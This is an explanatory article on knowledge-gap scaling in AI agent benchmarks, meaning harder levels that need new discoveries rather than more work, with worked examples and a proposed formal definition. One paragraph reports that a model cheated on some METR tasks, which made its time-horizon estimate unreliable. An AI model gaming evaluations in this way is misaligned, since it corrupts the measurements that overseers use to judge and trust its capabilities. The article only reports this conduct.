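# Knowledge-gap scaling in agent benchmarks

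## Difficulty levels in agent benchmarks and the case for new discoveries

Knowledge-gap scaling is a way of making benchmarks for AI agents harder. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed marking method, usually arranged from easy to hard. Under knowledge-gap scaling, an agent can complete a harder task only after finding out something about its surroundings that the easier tasks did not require. The form of the task and the marking stay the same. The usual alternative is to ask for more of the same work, such as more files, parts or steps. Two groups set out the newer design in the spring of 2026, reasoning that a long task may test how well an agent keeps going without testing whether it can work out how an unfamiliar thing behaves.

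### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Suppose someone asks an agent to rename a folder of holiday photographs, with names like IMG_0412, after the day of the holiday each one shows. The environment is whatever the agent can observe and act on, here the folder and its files. A language model by itself only produces text, so it also needs a harness, which is software that turns the text into actions such as opening a file, returns the results, stores notes and runs the loop until the job ends. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work for long stretches, stresses the distinction between agent and harness because the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

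The checker is the program that decides whether the result passes. For the photographs, it could compare each new name with a list of the correct dates. A level is one step in a series of increasing difficulty, such as ten photographs, then a hundred, then a thousand.

"Long-horizon" is harder to define. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions between its start and completion. This makes the horizon a property of the task, not the model. It is also separate from the amount of text a model can take in at once. Renaming a thousand photographs is a long-horizon task by a plain count of steps, even though an agent could do it while holding only the current photograph in view.

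Many short tasks do not make one long task by the stricter standard in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the nonprofit METR keeps its measurements of AI systems. METR wants a task to be a coherent unit that nobody could trivially split up. It describes solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as "a 1-hour task done 1000 times", since a thousand people could share the work. Its typical example of a task that really takes hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

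Now suppose that some of the photographs come from a camera with its clock still set to the time at home, so that pictures from late evening carry the next day's date. An agent can rename every file without error and still fail the check. It needs a rule, meaning a regularity of the environment that an agent can find by experiment, for example by comparing two pictures of the same sunset from two cameras. An agent's knowledge gap is the set of rules that a level requires and that the agent does not know when it starts. The gap depends on the agent as well as on the level, so an agent that has met the clock problem before has no gap here.

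### Two ways to make a task harder

A pair of lamp puzzles shows the contrast more sharply. They come from Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks and simple electrical wiring. A signal in the wire has a strength of at most 15 and loses one unit with every block, so it dies out within 15 blocks.

Size scaling makes a task harder by adding steps, parts or items under rules already in use. For example, an agent might build a device in which pressing a button lights four lamps a few blocks away, and then be asked for eight lamps at the same distance. It has more wire to lay and more chances to misplace a piece, but it can copy wiring it has already seen work.

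Suppose instead that the number of lamps stays at four and the distance grows to twenty blocks. The agent extends the wire and presses the button, but the lamps stay dark. The signal runs out after fifteen blocks, even though the wire is correctly built, so adding more wire or inspecting the joints again will not help. The agent needs a repeater, a component that takes in a weak signal and passes it on at full strength. To use it with understanding, the agent has to find out that signals fade and that a repeater restores them. The limit of fifteen blocks is an example of a mechanism threshold, the value of a parameter past which a solution that worked before fails unless the agent uses a new rule. Moving the lamps from ten blocks to twenty crosses this threshold, while moving them from five to ten does not, although both changes replace a single number in the instruction.

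Knowledge-gap scaling places the levels of a benchmark so that each one lies beyond a further threshold of this kind.

The eight-lamp puzzle above is tidier than the benchmark that inspired it. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) present SciCrafter, a set of Minecraft lamp tasks, and hold that even the step from four lamps to eight calls for a new idea. Wire in the game does not conduct diagonally, so the agent has to find a layout in which a central hub feeds smaller hubs. By their account, the step from 32 lamps to 64 then introduces fading signals and repeaters, along with 32 more lamps. Adding lamps can thus increase both the amount of work and the knowledge required, whereas the pair of puzzles above was chosen to avoid this.

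### Where the design was stated

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks and competitions, released its third benchmark in March 2026. It consists of small abstract games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and even the goal. The accompanying report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), requires every game to contain several mechanics, or rules. It calls a game built around a single mechanic that merely grows in size or difficulty an "anti-pattern", a software term for a common solution that developers advise against. Difficulty should come from composition, with later levels requiring the player to accumulate and combine what they learned in earlier ones.

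The Foundation wanted novelty because it believes that AI developers, on purpose or not, trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks, which differed from one another but shared a format. A developer can have a model generate such puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and learn from the successful attempts, repeating the process millions of times. A model with that much practice has little left to work out during the test.

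SciCrafter followed in April 2026, from researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, Peking University and Amazon, and states the principle more fully than the earlier work. Zhou and colleagues require their tasks to have a structured sequence of knowledge gaps "that require genuine discovery" and difficulty that scales automatically, without anyone redesigning each level by hand. In an appendix, they add that difficulty does not grow by "more blocks" alone, because the higher levels cross "mechanism thresholds". They also want the evaluation to remain "invariant" from level to level. For comparing levels, evaluation invariance means keeping the task form, interface, budget of attempts and checker the same.

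Zhou and colleagues were interested in what they call the discovery-to-application loop, in which people find out how something works and then build with it. This is hard to test in real science, since years can separate a finding from a working device and the experiments need hands or capable robots. A game shrinks the loop to a manageable size. They also argue that Minecraft suits this test because language models can recall the game's basics but have trouble recalling its low-level details exactly, which leaves something to discover.

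An earlier version, for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, was titled *Can Current Language Models Close the Discovery to Application Loop?* Its abstract made stronger claims in places. It said that raising the parameters "exponentially" increases the complexity of the construction and the knowledge it requires, while the April paper says "substantially". The workshop abstract also called the identification of knowledge gaps the primary limitation of the strongest models, whereas the April paper ranks it behind the general ability to apply knowledge. Both versions claim, in almost the same words, that scaling the parameters forces genuine discovery in place of memorised solutions.

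SciCrafter and the ARC games both make difficulty depend on more than quantity, but they build their levels differently. SciCrafter increases the numbers in a fixed task and assigns a particular piece of missing knowledge to each level. A studio of developers builds each ARC game separately, and a late level may be hard because it combines two earlier discoveries, with or without a new one.

### Why the difference matters

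Arguments about how close AI is to doing research by itself rely heavily on scores on long tasks. The best-known such score is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced with 170 tasks meant to capture skills for research or software engineering. METR has human experts do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half, so an agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take an expert about two hours.

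That length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that draws on reporting by The Information. METR's update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, offers its results as evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research and development.

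Companies have tied commitments to that question. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic will have met the threshold when AI capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research by AI plausibly explains the speed-up. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed it already, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check this conclusion and have to rely on public benchmark scores.

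How far those scores generalize is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and half an hour, so increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

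Agents could perform unevenly on tasks of the same length because those tasks mix long work with new work. METR's debugging example contains both, since the programmer has to keep track of many steps and find out what is wrong with the system. Another week-long task might consist of familiar steps in a difficult order, yet both would be measured as a week of work. An agent that never loses its place might be poor at noticing that a signal fades with distance, while another might notice the fading at once but wire the thirtieth lamp backwards.

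Some evidence suggests that progress is uneven in something like this way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations in the November update useful, even as scores on automatically checkable tasks kept climbing. But designing a useful evaluation takes judgment, and an agent could be bad at it but good at experiments. Evidence about discovery has to come from tasks where success depends on making a discovery, and knowledge-gap scaling is supposed to supply such tasks.

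### The argument in four premises

Neither SciCrafter nor the ARC Prize Foundation explains step by step why falling scores would imply missing discoveries. The simplest version of the argument is as follows.

1. **Adding work without adding rules tests execution, not discovery.** Execution means carrying out steps correctly once the agent has the rules and the plan it needs. An agent that has lit one lamp at four blocks may need care, planning and memory to light sixty more at the same distance, but it does not need to learn anything further about how wiring behaves.

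2. **A designer can build a level that an agent cannot pass without a rule it lacks.** The lamps at twenty blocks are meant to be such a level for an agent that does not know about fading signals. The premise says that effort, luck and ingenuity with the old rules will not get the agent through, and that the rule really is missing from what the agent brings along.

3. **The form of the task and the checker can stay the same meanwhile.** The agent receives the same kind of instruction at every level, with the same tools and the same budget of attempts, and the same program decides whether it has passed. Only the parameters change, so a lower score does not come from a different kind of test.

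4. **So a drop in success between levels shows a failure to discover.** The agent passed the earlier level with the rules it had. The next level requires one more, and the test is otherwise the same. If the agent now fails, the argument goes, it fails because it did not find the rule.

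## Benchmarks that add only more work

According to the first premise, adding work without adding rules tests execution rather than discovery. If so, an agent's success rate should fall on longer tasks even when it already knows everything it needs. Simple arithmetic shows how steep the fall can be.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and that a single mistake makes the task fail. The agent then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. If it gets 99% of steps right, it completes 61% of tasks with 50 steps, 37% of those with 100 and 13% of those with 200. The agent fails longer tasks more often only because they give it more chances to make a mistake, since its success rate at each step stays the same.

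Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to find the longest task an agent can complete with a chosen probability *s*. Setting *pⁿ* equal to *s* gives *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. For a 50% chance of success, *n* is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. This gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long, though it would hardly show on a test of short questions.

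Real agents depart from these assumptions in both directions. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes does better than the formula predicts. If it repairs nine out of ten, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But if a command fails without a warning and the agent continues as though it had worked, one mistake spoils many later steps.

Averages over different tasks can also mislead. An agent that makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98% of the steps right on the other half has an average step accuracy of 99%. If each task has a hundred steps, the agent completes 57% of them, compared with the 37% that the formula gives. Chen and colleagues conclude that no theory yet predicts how performance declines over long tasks. The formula is therefore best used as a baseline for how far scores can fall when the agent has nothing to discover.

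### A task that is only long

Sinha and colleagues also ran the cleanest experiment of this kind. They gave a model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "drive" stood for 12 and "alone" for −5, the correct total would be 12 after the first word and 7 after the second. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so only the length of the task changed.

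The first test used models of several sizes from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 words. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per word would produce that result, so a model that starts near 100% must become less accurate as it goes on. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by scoring each addition separately, so adding the right number to a wrong total still counted as correct.

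To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers that the model could see. With a hundred turns of correct answers in the record, small models were still less accurate than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text alone makes the task harder for them. The largest models stayed nearly perfect. But inserting wrong answers made the large models less accurate too, and their accuracy fell further as more were added, possibly because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

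Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete much longer sums in a single answer. In September 2025, models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V3, could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The *pⁿ* formula implies that GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540.

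There seems to be no public rerun of this experiment on 2026 models. The closest later evidence comes from *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which contains 46 long command-line tasks and gives credit for partial progress. Grok 4.5, the best model tested in July, earned at least 95% of the credit on 13 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on seven. The developers see execution over long stretches as the bottleneck, but the scores alone cannot separate execution from the tasks' other demands. The test also did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

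Size scaling also depends on the agent's tools. The models in the running-sum experiment had to do the adding themselves. An agent that can run code could write a few lines to add the numbers, and would then do about the same amount of work for two thousand words as for twenty. It could likewise rename a thousand photographs with a script. A longer task can thus reward an agent for thinking of a better method, even though the environment contains no new rule. The first premise is strictly true only when such shortcuts are unavailable or the agent already uses them.

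### Sudden collapses without new rules

A 2025 dispute concerned the same question. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) reported that reasoning models solved small versions but failed on larger ones, and they interpreted this as a limit on the models' reasoning. Critics replied that a full list of moves for the tallest towers would exceed the models' output limits.

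Sinha and colleagues argued instead that the models knew the correct plan but failed to carry it out, since they had followed it for many moves before going wrong. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve 88% of towers with seven disks, 36% with ten and fewer than 2% with twelve. The collapse looks sudden because every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A steep drop is therefore possible without any change in the models' understanding, although this does not prove that they failed for that reason.

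Agents collapse in a similar way on more practical tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured a task's length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so that wasted moves would not make an easy task count as long. They then lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as extra permission checks, or by joining several tasks. The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. This happened on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, though at different lengths.

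Under knowledge-gap scaling, a mechanism threshold should also produce a sharp drop, so a designer cannot tell from the shape of the curve alone which kind of difficulty the agent has met.

However, agents still had some things to find out in the longer tasks. Wang and colleagues extended some of these tasks by nesting one goal inside another, which makes planning harder as well as longer. In one failure they describe, an agent assumed that every table in a database had a creation-date column and kept inventing such columns, though it could have checked by looking at the tables. Part of the drop in performance on "longer" tasks may therefore come from agents that did not examine their surroundings.

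### Benchmarks that grow in several ways at once

Many benchmarks combine more work with more rules and report a single score. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) presents 37 puzzles on small grids, each at four levels of difficulty. A higher level can bring a larger grid, more objects, more randomness and a longer time limit all at once. The average success rate of four agents falls from 54.8% on the easy level to 17.3% on the expert level.

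Most of the puzzles grow mainly in size. In one, the agent walks to a visible goal, and higher levels add obstacles and space. But RuleInduction adds hidden rules, and so does a puzzle in which the agent must infer a rule from demonstrations. An average over all 37 puzzles cannot show how much each kind of growth contributed to the drop in success. Size could account for much of the drop. If one task followed the *pⁿ* formula, making it about three times as long would lower success from 54.8% to 17.3%.

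The agents make the result harder to interpret. Three of the four are language models, and Berseth's harness shows them only the current state of the grid, with no history of what they have tried. Without that history, an agent can hardly compare the results of two experiments, so its failure to find a hidden rule may come from the harness. The fourth agent learns by trial and error, starting from scratch on every puzzle and level. Its success falls from 60.6% on the easy level to 10.4% on the expert one, but it carries no knowledge from one to the other, so the drop is not evidence of a rule missing from what it learned earlier. Berseth could not afford to test the largest models.

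*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places agents in three artificial worlds with hidden rules and asks them to describe how each one works. In the Mystery Grid, an agent walks across a board of letters to discover what each letter does to its score or its energy. One letter, for instance, adds two points when the number of steps so far is divisible by three and subtracts one point otherwise. The heaviest runs average more than 400 tool calls and more than 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

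Luo and colleagues raised the limit on exploration from 25 steps to as many as 150 without adding rules or changing what there was to discover. The answer does not get longer, so this is not size scaling in the usual sense. The agent only has more chances to experiment, which should help it if anything. GLM-4.5, the model they tested, peaked at 7.3 out of 100 in the Mystery Grid with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. In a genetics laboratory for imaginary organisms, it did best with the shortest run. It helped to change the harness so that it cleared the record of the run when it grew too long and prompted the agent to reread its own notes.

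A separate experiment did add rules. Luo and colleagues varied the number of letters in the Mystery Grid from one to five and let GLM-4.5 explore without a limit. Its score fell with each added letter, and they concluded that long horizons limited the agent more than the difficulty of inferring any single rule did. But the score is the share of the rules that the agent identified, so the denominator grows with each letter. Multiplying the share by the number of rules gives the number identified, which follows a different pattern.

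| Hidden rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published score (% of rules identified) | 34.4 | 14.1 | 9.37 | 7.03 | 5.62 |
| Average number of rules identified per run | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The percentages match 11 correct rules in 32 runs with one letter, and nine in 32 runs with each of two, three, four and five letters. The decline from two letters to five therefore comes entirely from dividing nine by a larger number. Even with only one rule to find, the agent missed it about two times in three. This suggests trouble with discovery itself, contrary to Luo and colleagues' conclusion, though results from one 2025 model cannot show whether later models have the same trouble.

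### More material, same difficulty

A task can also get bigger without giving the agent more to do. In its report on training agents to work with files, websites and code, the AI company Apodex (2026) argues that adding files, pages or text does not make a task harder as long as the path to the right source remains obvious. For example, an agent can easily find a budget in a folder of ten thousand files if one file is plainly labelled as the approved budget.

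For tasks that consist mainly of finding information, Apodex estimates the pressure on the agent. It counts the plausible sources that take a lot of effort to inspect, adds the number of necessary steps from one piece of evidence to the next, and divides the total by the number of tool calls allowed. For example, twelve plausible budgets and three steps between documents, with a limit of 30 calls, give a pressure of 0.5. Irrelevant files don't count, so adding a thousand holiday photographs would leave the pressure at 0.5. Adding fifteen more drafts of the budget would double it.

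Apodex offers the ratio as a rough guide for designing training tasks, not as a general law of difficulty, and code tasks need other measures. Still, the ratio explains why an environment's visible size is a poor indicator of the work in it. In the *pⁿ* formula, the photographs do not increase *n*, because the agent never has to open them. The extra drafts do increase *n*, but the agent may also have to learn how the office names its files to tell an approved budget from an old one. A designer who wants to scale size alone has to add necessary steps without adding puzzles like this.

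### Why length is still worth measuring

Size scaling has advantages for that designer. A program can generate new running sums without limit, so a model gains nothing from having memorised old ones. The prompt contains all the necessary knowledge, so the designer doesn't have to guess what the model already knows. When a model fails such a test, the cause is much easier to narrow down than in a game with many undisclosed rules.

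Real jobs are also long, and an employer who delegates one usually wants all of it done. Suppose an agent has an even chance of completing a 40-hour job and is equally likely to fail in each hour. The *pⁿ* formula then gives it an 80% chance on jobs of about 13 hours, and a 99% chance only on jobs of about 35 minutes. Anyone who needs near certainty can therefore delegate far less than the 40-hour figure suggests. Better execution would extend these job lengths even if the agent never learned to discover anything.

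METR's time horizon only partly measures this kind of progress. It is based on how long humans take to complete tasks, including the time they spend puzzled, so a longer horizon can come from better discovery as well as better execution.

Fithian's finding that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take half an hour fits this view. If each minute of human work added the same risk of failure, an agent that completed 97% of two-minute tasks would complete only 63% of half-hour ones. The small rise in difficulty suggests that something other than the amount of work makes many of the shorter tasks hard.

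The horizon has become difficult to measure at its upper end. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, only five took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. With so few long tasks, a few results can change the estimate substantially. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66.

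Cheating then made the estimates even less certain. In June 2026, METR could not give a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert lists three estimates, which differ because of how the cheating is scored, not because of task length: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

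METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra is among the models that reached the working-week mark, but Newsroom America reports that models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument may be a short task with no hidden rules, so the difference between execution and discovery does not fully explain the gap between checkable tasks and judgment.

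Novelty may explain why agents do better on some METR tasks than on others of the same length, though the evidence so far is weak. Among the software tasks in METR's earlier collection, knowing whether a task requires new ideas or unfamiliar methods barely improves predictions of agent failure once you know how long the task takes humans. But nearly all of those tasks can be scored automatically, and many resemble work that AI companies train their models on, so they may contain too little novelty for its effect to show.

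## What it means for a level to require new knowledge

The second premise was that a designer can build a level that an agent cannot pass without a rule it lacks. Checking this requires a way to decide which rules a level needs. Zhou and colleagues list the knowledge that agents must discover at each level of a lamp task, but they give no test that others could use to confirm the list, and neither does the ARC Prize Foundation. The definition below is therefore new, and is meant to make their idea exact.

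### A definition

Take a level together with its checker, its tools and its budget of attempts.

- The level requires a rule if no agent that acts in ignorance of the rule passes within the budget more often than by luck.
- An agent's knowledge gap is, as before, the set of required rules that it lacks at the start.
- A step from one level to the next is knowledge-gap scaling if it adds a required rule, and size scaling if it adds work but no required rule.

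An agent acts in ignorance of a rule if none of its choices depends on the rule. An agent holds a rule if it can state the rule or reliably act on it when the situation clearly calls for it. "Luck" means the pass rate of an agent that guesses wherever the rule would have determined its choice. A level requires a rule only if some agent that starts without the rule can find it and pass. Without this condition, an impossible level would count as requiring every rule, because an agent ignorant of any given rule would always fail it.

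A level does not require a rule if even one agent can pass it reliably without knowing that rule. Low scores alone therefore cannot show that a rule is required, because the next agent might find another way. The designer needs an argument from how the environment works, such as that a Minecraft signal of strength 15 cannot cross twenty blocks of wire unaided. Even a good argument can miss an alternative. In this case, players can restore the fading signal with two torches in a row, so distance alone does not make the rule about repeaters necessary.

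### When either of two rules will do

The holiday photographs have the same problem as the torches. An agent can date the evening pictures by finding out that one camera's clock runs three hours ahead. But if the owner also photographed breakfast every morning, an agent that notices this can instead go through the files in numerical order and start a new day at each breakfast. The level then requires neither rule, since an agent that lacks one can pass with the other. Under the definition, a step up to this level therefore counts as size scaling, which is wrong because an agent that has found neither rule will fail.

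Psychologists encountered this with school tests. *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces* (Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues, 1990) gives the example of a student who can solve three linear equations in three unknowns. The student may know about determinants, how to invert a matrix, how to add and subtract equations, or any combination of these. In its model, a problem can therefore have several "competencies", each a set of skills sufficient to solve it.

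Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A note on knowledge structures delineated by fuzzy skill multimaps*, write this as a formula. If μ(*q*) is the collection of competencies for problem *q*, a person with the set of skills *F* can solve

*p*(*F*) = { *q* : *C* ⊆ *F* for at least one *C* in μ(*q*) },

that is, every problem for which the person has all the skills in at least one competency. A level requires a rule only if the rule belongs to every one of its competencies. The folder with the breakfasts has two competencies, {clock} and {breakfast}, which have no member in common.

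The formula suggests a corrected definition, in which a step is knowledge-gap scaling if at least one set of rules that was enough for the earlier level is not enough for the later one. This definition covers both the simple case and the breakfast examples.

In the version that Cao and colleagues study, an agent has each skill to a degree between 0 and 1, which suits rules that involve a number. For example, an agent that knows roughly how far ahead the clock runs can date a picture taken at 10:30 p.m., but it needs the exact difference to date a picture of fireworks taken at 11:55 p.m. A designer can therefore widen a gap by requiring a more precise version of a rule that the agent partly knows.

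### Passing without understanding, and failing with it

Whether a level requires a rule depends on the number of attempts allowed as much as on the environment, because some agents pass by trial and error. Suppose that five evening photographs could each belong to either of two days, and that the checker reports only whether the whole folder is right. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to date the five, so an agent with fifty attempts, as many as Zhou and colleagues allow on each SciCrafter task, can try them all and is certain to pass without the clock rule. With ten such photographs there are 1,024 ways, and fifty different guesses succeed less than 5% of the time. The larger level therefore requires the clock rule, even though it seems only to add more photographs.

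An agent might also always date evening pictures correctly but be unable to explain how. One could test what it has learned by giving it a folder from a camera whose clock is behind, so that pictures taken just after midnight carry the previous day's date. If the agent adjusts, its choices depend on the rule, so it has learned the rule even if it can't state it. If it still moves late pictures back by a day, it has only kept a solution that worked once.

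The reverse happens when an agent can explain that travellers forget to reset their cameras, but renames the folder without checking any clocks. It fails because it acts in ignorance of the rule. But it held the rule from the start, so its gap is empty and its failure is not a failure to discover. This is why the definition has separate tests for acting in ignorance of a rule and for holding it.

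The two kinds of failure produce the same score and are hard to tell apart using hints. Zhou and colleagues gave agents hints that named a topic, such as "signal decay ratio", without explaining how it worked. Such a hint may improve one agent's performance by prompting it to run an experiment, and another's by reminding it of something it already knew.

### Inventions and new combinations

Sometimes an agent lacks an idea rather than a fact about the environment, as with the hub layout for eight lamps. Zhou and colleagues list the rule about diagonal wiring under their four-lamp level, and anyone who knows that rule can work out the hubs with pencil and paper, without running an experiment. By the definition above, the eight-lamp level therefore adds no required rule.

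The hub may still be hard to think of. Stefanutti and Albert, in *Skill Assessment in Problem Solving*, treat joining known operations as a separate mental operation, which a person reaches by deduction or insight. An agent that never thinks of the hub fails before execution, which begins only once there is a plan. A level can therefore add no rule and still test more than execution, which is an exception to the first premise. "Size scaling" is a poor name for such a step, and a designer would do well to list inventions separately from rules.

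Much the same applies to the ARC Prize Foundation's preference for difficulty through composition. A late level that only combines earlier discoveries leaves no knowledge gap, unless the mechanics interact in a way that nobody could deduce from either alone. Such an interaction is a further rule to learn. In Minecraft, for example, a signal entering a repeater from the side can lock it in its current state, which nobody could work out from how signals run straight through repeaters.

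### Obscurity, looking things up, and changed worlds

A level can also be hard because of obscurity, meaning that it hides information no experiment would reveal. For example, a checker might accept "Day 03" but reject "Day 3", and give the agent one submission and no explanation. An agent that submits "Day 3" fails because it had no way to learn the required format. A level counts as requiring new knowledge only if some agent can start without the rule, find it and pass, which excludes obscure levels.

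A level that requires the agent to find a password in one of the photographs tests searching, because the password is a single fact that doesn't help the agent predict anything about other files. An agent can sometimes look up rules too. If the folder contains the camera's manual, or the harness includes web search, the agent may read about the clock instead of comparing two sunsets. It starts with the same knowledge gap either way, but if it could look up the rule, passing is not evidence that it can experiment. In some of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the helper agent that runs experiments for the main agent receives a basic Minecraft wiki along with its instructions, so its successes may involve some reading.

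Designers can also change the rules of the world between tasks. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) call this environment scaling in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. They describe an environment as an executable set of rules that fixes the possible states, the available actions, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task is a goal within that environment, with constraints, starting conditions and a test of success. Task scaling widens the range of tasks under fixed rules, while environment scaling produces environments with "meaningfully different executable rule-sets".

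Knowledge-gap scaling, as defined above, is a kind of task scaling. The camera's clock was wrong all along, but the error only began to matter when the evening pictures were added. Size scaling is also task scaling, since the number of photographs is a starting condition. The distinction that Zhang and colleagues draw therefore does not separate longer tasks from tasks that need a discovery, but it does help to interpret a drop in an agent's score. In a fixed world, an agent can find a rule before it needs it, for instance by comparing the two cameras while the folder still holds only pictures taken at noon. If the designer resets the clock between levels so that it runs two hours slow, what the agent learned earlier becomes false. A drop in its score may then come from holding on to the old rule rather than missing a new one.

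Zhang and colleagues count two environments as different for an agent only if some way of acting would lead to different observations in the two. By that standard, a game in which a new kind of object first appears on the fourth level is hard to classify. The program may contain the object's behaviour from the beginning, but no player could observe it on the first three levels.

### Guttman's scale

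Calling a series of tasks "levels" implies that they have an order. In 1944, the sociologist Guttman described what a strict order would be, using as one example the claim that one student knows more arithmetic than another. *Stochastic Guttman Order* explains that on his ideal scale, the number of items a person passes determines exactly which ones they passed. Someone who passes three items out of five has passed the three easiest.

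Guttman made a chart with a row for each type of person and a column for each possible answer, then reordered the rows and columns to see whether the marks could form a parallelogram. The answers can be expressed as functions of a single quantity if and only if the marks can form this pattern, which he called "necessary and sufficient" in a passage that *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998) reprints.

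A benchmark that reports only the highest level an agent reached relies on its levels forming a Guttman scale, in which an agent that passes one level also passes every lower one. Four items allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns of passes and failures, and only five of these fit a given order. According to *Some results of ordering theory for guttman scaling*, four or more items are very unlikely to form such a scale.

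### Knowledge spaces

Knowledge can be ordered without forming a single sequence. Doignon and Falmagne (1985) described a person's knowledge state as the set of questions in a field that the person can solve. Only some sets are possible states, because some questions require knowledge that others test. They assumed that the union of any two states is also a state, since two people who teach each other everything they know could both end up with the combined set. This assumption makes the collection of states a "knowledge space".

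Falmagne and colleagues illustrated the theory with five problems from school mathematics. The five problems have 32 subsets, each a conceivable state. A plausible arrangement of prerequisites leaves ten possible states if each problem has one fixed set of prerequisites, and 15 if some problems can be reached by more than one route. When they fitted the theory to the answers of 497 high-school students, nine states were enough to describe the data well. For a larger set of 24 algebra problems, an expert spent about seven hours answering questions of the form "if a student fails these, will the student also fail that one?" The expert's answers reduced nearly 17 million conceivable states to 312.

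A single score loses most of the information about which items a student can solve. In *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, Doignon and Falmagne (2015) mention a set of 37 algebra items with 4,615 possible states, where a state is the set of items a student can solve. Of these states, 217 contain exactly 25 items, so students in all 217 would get the same mark despite knowing different things.

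The theory also identifies what a learner is ready for next. The "outer fringe" of a state *K* is the set of items outside *K* that can each be added to it individually to form another state. In ALEKS, a teaching program built on the theory, students who take on an item from their outer fringe succeed in learning it about 93% of the time. Those students have a program teaching them, while an agent facing a hidden rule has to come up with the question by itself. For agents, the fringe therefore marks what is within reach but doesn't imply a similar success rate.

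### Four rules worked through

Suppose that a designer builds four levels out of the holiday folder, using these rules:

- *Copy*: the date in the file list is when someone copied the picture, while the time of shooting is stored inside the file.
- *Clock*: one camera runs three hours ahead.
- *Reset*: the owner corrected that camera partway through the holiday, so the error stops at a certain picture.
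- *Chat*: pictures that friends sent through a messaging app have lost their stored time, but the app put the date into the file name.

Level 1 requires only *copy*. Levels 2, 3 and 4 add *clock*, *reset* and *chat* in turn, and each keeps all the earlier requirements.

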